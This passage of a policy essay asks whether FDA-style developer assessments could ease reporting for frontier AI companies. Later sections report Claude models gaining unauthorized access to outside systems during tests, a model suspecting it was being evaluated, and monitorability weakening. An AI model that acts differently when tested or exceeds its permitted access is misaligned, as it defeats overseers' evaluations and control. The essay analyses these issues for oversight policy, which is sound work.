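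In the middle case, suppose each site with relief makes ten changes a year under a lighter category, and that poor sites get one change in 20 wrong and good sites one in 200. The 40 poor sites would then get 20 of their 400 changes wrong, and the 720 good sites would get 36 of their 7,200 wrong. About a twentieth of the sites would cause more than a third of the bad changes. But good sites would still cause most of them, so FDA would have to check changes afterward even if its assessment never made a mistake.

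The assessment's error rate can't be calculated from the share of sites that pass, which FDA reports as 95%. If 5 sites in 100 are poor and the assessment catches all of them, 95% pass and none of those is poor. If 25 in 100 are poor and the assessment catches only five, 95% still pass, but about a fifth of them are poor.

A second assessment would help if its mistakes were independent of those in the first. Each would miss one poor site in five, so the two together would miss one in 25, and eight of the 200 poor sites would get relief instead of 40. But two assessors who read the same inspection reports will often make the same mistake, so a visit like those in the European pilot would add more than a second reading of those reports.

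## Whether the same arrangement could work for AI developers

FDA has already tried a similar arrangement for software. In July 2017 it launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot for software that is itself a medical device, such as a phone app that looks for an irregular heartbeat. Developers can change an app far more often than a drug manufacturer replaces a blender, but the law on medical devices dated from 1976. FDA wanted to appraise the company first and then spend less time on each product.

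### The Software Precertification pilot

FDA picked nine companies, including Apple and Fitbit, from more than 100 applicants, according to Applied Clinical Trials. It stopped at nine because an agency needs approval from the White House budget office to ask ten or more organizations for the same information. FDA's later quality maturity pilots for drug sites also had nine places each, perhaps for the same reason.

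Under the plan summarized in FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, FDA would appraise a company, decide whether a particular product needed review before sale, and shorten the review if it did. The company would then track how the product performed in real use.

The appraisals covered patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and whether the company had a proactive culture. FDA staff visited some companies, met others remotely, and talked to people in roles from software engineering to customer service. Change control was one of 12 areas they considered. *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (FDA, 2022) explains that staff learned more from performance figures than from written procedures alone. FDA collected 250 possible measures and sorted them into nine groups, such as complaints, defects and rollbacks, in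 which a developer withdraws a faulty release and restores the previous version.

FDA tested the idea in two ways. Reviewers first reexamined old submissions, with an appraisal summary in place of some of the usual software documents. They could work with a statement that the company was precertified or with a detailed report, but summaries with an intermediate level of detail raised more questions than they answered. European drug inspectors face much the same choice between a line on a GMP certificate and a full report. FDA then compared ordinary reviews of new products with mock reviews that drew on appraisals. It still decided every case by ordinary review, so no participant got a product to market sooner because of its appraisal.

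When FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, it concluded that the plan was "not practical to implement" under existing law. It had to limit the tests to the De Novo route, which is for novel devices of low to moderate risk, and the nine companies had few of those. When FDA accepts a De Novo device, it also sets conditions that apply to equivalent devices from any manufacturer, so if it relaxed the conditions because it trusted one company, a competitor it hadn't appraised could claim the same treatment. FDA also couldn't require participants to supply extra information, and the information they volunteered was hard to compare.

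Congress could fix all of this. Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program* reported during the pilot that at least one medical technology group thought FDA needed Congress's approval anyway. Steve Silverman, who used to run FDA's device compliance work, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* that the idea deserves a second look and more support from Congress.

A new law would not remove the other limit FDA found, which is that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. FDA considered those reviews especially valuable for novel or high-risk devices. A company with excellent engineers can still write a heartbeat app that works badly in patients with a rare condition. FDA could not yet identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal would be enough. It did expect appraisals to shorten reviews by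 covering the parts that hardly vary between a company's products, such as how the company tests its code.

FDA caused some of the trouble itself by beginning the appraisals without fixed criteria, which made the results too vague to support regulatory decisions. The drug scheme had a better start because Congress had already let FDA assign changes to lighter reporting categories, and because a company must have an effective PQS and also justify each category scientifically.

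### Rules that depend on the AI developer

Much AI regulation targets individual models. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that rules for the most advanced AI should instead apply to companies, based on a measure such as annual spending on AI research. Training thresholds go out of date as methods change. Many risks also depend on what a company does across all its models, such as how it protects them from theft or uses them internally before release.

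That is close to FDA's reasoning for precertification, but a rule can also single out certain developers just to give them more work. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers that build "frontier" (the most advanced) models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and release a report with each new or substantially modified model. They must also assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and file quarterly summaries, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*. The law requires the same reports from these developers whatever their record.

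The European Union offers a modest concession to companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission has said it will concentrate on whether they follow the code. Other companies have to demonstrate compliance in their own way and can expect more requests for information. The Commission may also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. However, companies get these benefits by signing and following the code, without first proving that their processes work. They also take on detailed duties, such as sending the Commission a safety report on each of their riskiest models.

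A California bill, SB 813, came closer to rewarding good processes. As introduced in 2025, it would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, who could then use the certificate as a defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The legislature didn't pass it that year. Certification wouldn't have reduced the number of reports developers had to file, and a lenient certifier could have weakened the pressure that lawsuits put on careless companies. Senator Cynthia Lummis's federal RISE Act, also from 2025, proposed limited immunity for developers that publish certain technical documents, but it didn't require an assessment of their processes.

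*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the most recent U.S. agreement, a voluntary accord on frontier models that President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord closely resembles a quality system with management review on paper, but it creates no legal duties and offers companies nothing in return.

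Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wants binding rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and audits, and host embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access like an employee's. To control the pace of development, the government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

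None of the five elements rewards a good record. The outline is also far from becoming law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that it received a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled in Congress, though this could change when Democrats take control in January.

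| Rule or proposal | Status | Adds duties | Relief for good processes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Law in California | Yes | None |
| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | Yes | Some, for signing and following it |
| SB 813 | Not passed in 2025 | For developers that want a certificate | A defense in court |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Only as promises | None |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal | Yes | None |

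### Which parts already exist for AI

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparisons with drug manufacturing in the next table are inferences from the rules and practices in both industries.

| Part | Drug manufacturing | AI in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline of reporting duties | Categories from prior approval to annual report | Reports and notices, but generally no prior approval |
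| Agreed standard for the process | ICH Q10, on top of GMP | Partial: the EU code and companies' own frameworks |
| Assessor with access | Government inspectors with legal powers | Partial: mostly outside groups that companies invite in |
| Later checks | Inspections, defect reports, complaints | Partial: incident reports, repeat assessments, searches of records |
| Withdrawal | Return to the ordinary categories after a bad inspection | None, because there is little relief to withdraw |

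The first row is the biggest obstacle. A drug company values a CBE-30 because a PAS could hold up its larger batches for months. An AI developer in California or the European Union can generally release a new model without waiting for a regulator's approval, so a regulator can't reward it with a shorter wait. California could let a trusted developer replace its quarterly summaries with an annual one, but that would save a large company very little.

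Amodei's waiting period would be at least twice as long as the wait for a CBE-30, so an exemption would be valuable, and developers with good records would presumably ask for one. But the waiting period is meant to slow down changes whose results are hard to foresee, and even the One Voice of Quality companies would keep prior approval for high-risk changes.

Regulators would also have to decide which changes are small. In FDA's blender example, a tenfold increase in scale goes in the annual report because the powder should behave much the same. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, so a tenfold increase in training would be poorly suited to light reporting. A developer could more safely agree in advance on minor changes, such as a security fix to the app people use to access the model.

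Writing an audit checklist for AI developers would be fairly easy, but it is hard to know what a good result looks like. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests that auditors could examine dangerous capabilities and safeguards, systems such as access controls and incident response, and governance matters such as who approves a release. A drug inspector can check whether tablets release 80% of their drug in 30 minutes, but there is no such figure for an AI model's obedience. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Cotra argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies' safety claims are also too imprecise to verify.

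METR has come closest to acting as an assessor of developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot, begun in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. In its June progress report, METR (2026) concluded that assessing a company periodically was a much more promising way to find misalignment risks than assessing one model at its public release. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.) This supports judging the developer, although METR was not considering reduced reporting.

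Access improved further in October. Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and workspace, and kept no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). But Anthropic could still redact private information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential details from other AI developers. Readers learn METR's main conclusions but can't check most of the reasoning behind them.

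In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic socially, has too few staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. The lack of independent authority is the most serious problem for anyone who wants to copy the drug scheme, because a drug site can't lawfully turn away an FDA inspector whose findings it dislikes. The European Commission has legal power to demand information and access to models, which is part of what METR lacks.

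Later checks can be far more thorough for AI than for drugs, as one case at Anthropic shows. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across these in August while preparing material for METR and found a fourth incident, from January.

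Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious. No drug inspector could do anything similar with paper batch records. But the first search covered only the places where Anthropic believed the problem could be, so it failed in the same way as an inspection that relies on a site's own change log. The fourth incident came to light about seven months after it happened, and only because outsiders were going to read the files.

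Withdrawal, the last part of the arrangement, depends on the first. When a drug site loses its lighter reporting categories, changes such as larger batches need prior approval again, whereas a developer that lost a concession on its quarterly summaries would only have to resume filing them. AI regulators also have no equivalent of the OAI classification, so there is no shared signal that the relief has ended.

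### A clean record from limited models

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's argument that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

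A process's record is a poor basis for judging it when past work was easier or less risky than future work. A site that makes only simple tablets may go years without a defect, but its record is weak evidence that it could make a sterile injection. Similarly, an AI developer may have avoided disaster because its models weren't capable of causing one.

A record without catastrophes is weak evidence that a developer has a good process, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that with limited models, the chance of a catastrophe each year is 0.1% for a developer with a good process and 0.2% for one with a poor process. If an assessor initially considers the two equally likely, five years without a catastrophe raise the probability that the developer's process is good from 50% to only 50.1%. With more capable models, the yearly chances might be 1% and 20%. Five years without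 a catastrophe would then raise the probability to 74%, but society would have run a large risk to collect that evidence.

METR's other reviews suggest that better evidence would be how carefully a developer reasons about risk. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, such as its own tests, and it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. The company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a no. An assessor can judge this kind of reasoning before anything goes wrong, much as an inspector can read a drug site's risk assessments. FDA's reviewers ask for more evidence when a site has an excellent PQS but weak scientific support, and an AI regulator could do the same when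 a developer reaches a plausible conclusion by a poor argument.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If a company and its assessor can't tell whether a model has crossed such a threshold, they will also struggle to agree on the model's reporting category.

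### Products that may recognize a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, an early version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Good behavior in those tests is therefore weaker evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary use, although the finding doesn't show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a capable model could act harmless during an evaluation and differently afterward, and that this will become harder to detect as models improve.

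A drug site can tidy its files before an inspection, but its tablets dissolve at the same rate whether or not an inspector is present. An inspector who doubts the company's account can take a sample and test it. An AI developer and its model might both look better during an assessment, so a long list of passed tests is weaker evidence of a sound process for an AI developer than for a drug site.

The natural remedy is to rely more on what happens in real use, as FDA does with complaints and field alerts. Developers often have a second AI system monitor the first by reading its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A regulator that relaxed its reviews because developers monitor their models well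 would be relying on a safeguard that may work less well with the next model.

### The case for copying the arrangement

METR's preference for assessing companies and FDA's experience with software both support judging a developer as a whole. Security, monitoring and how managers decide on releases affect every model a company makes. Examining them from scratch for each model would be wasteful, and an assessor who looked only at finished models could miss risks from internal use.

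The remaining arguments are inferences from the drug scheme. AI developers change their products too often for a regulator to approve every change in advance, so the regulator would have to leave many changes to the companies' own change management. There are also few frontier developers. FDA has to assess sites from files partly because there are so many sites, whereas a small team could get to know five or six AI companies well and return to each several times a year.

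A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also quickly restore the previous version, whereas FDA can do nothing about tablets that patients have already taken. Notification followed by a quick rollback would be sensible for a chatbot that has started giving bad cooking advice.

### The case against it

Fast change also makes an assessment go out of date. METR's reviews of the models Anthropic had in July appeared in October and November. An 18-month-old drug inspection may still be accurate because the site may still use the same machines and procedures. Over the same period, an AI developer could replace its models several times, and the model that trust was based on might no longer be in use.

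Mistakes are more serious when there are few developers. In the earlier hypothetical example, 40 of the 760 sites with lighter reporting were poor, and each could harm only the patients who took its own medicines. If a regulator wrongly trusts one of five frontier developers, a fifth of the field gets lighter reporting it hasn't earned. Five companies are also too few for a study to show whether the assessment works, because researchers need many comparable changes from both good and poor organizations.

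Some harm from AI can't be reversed. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can't recall them as a manufacturer recalls a batch. Rolling back a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. By the time Anthropic found the January incident, the outside system had long since been breached. Lighter reporting relies on catching mistakes afterward, so it suits risks like a faulty chatbot reply much better than risks like help with a biological weapon.

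The strongest objection is that AI developers may meet only the first of the ICH Q10 annex's two conditions for easier changes, which are an effective PQS and a sound understanding of the product. Drug companies can often explain why a finer lubricant slows dissolution, but Taylor and colleagues write that AI developers "cannot yet guarantee" that their systems will always behave as intended. A developer might therefore have diligent staff, complete records and an independent audit and still not know what to test for, like the careful site that bought a tablet without its development reports.

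FDA's software pilot suggests a way to divide the work. One assessment of the developer could cover security, record keeping and incident response for all its models, so the company wouldn't have to repeat that material in every report. Each new frontier model would still need its own review of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, just as each new heartbeat app would still need evidence that it works in patients. Minor updates could require only a notification. But neither California nor the European Union currently makes developers generally wait for such a review before releasing a model, so a regulator would have to introduce that requirement before it could relax it for anyone.
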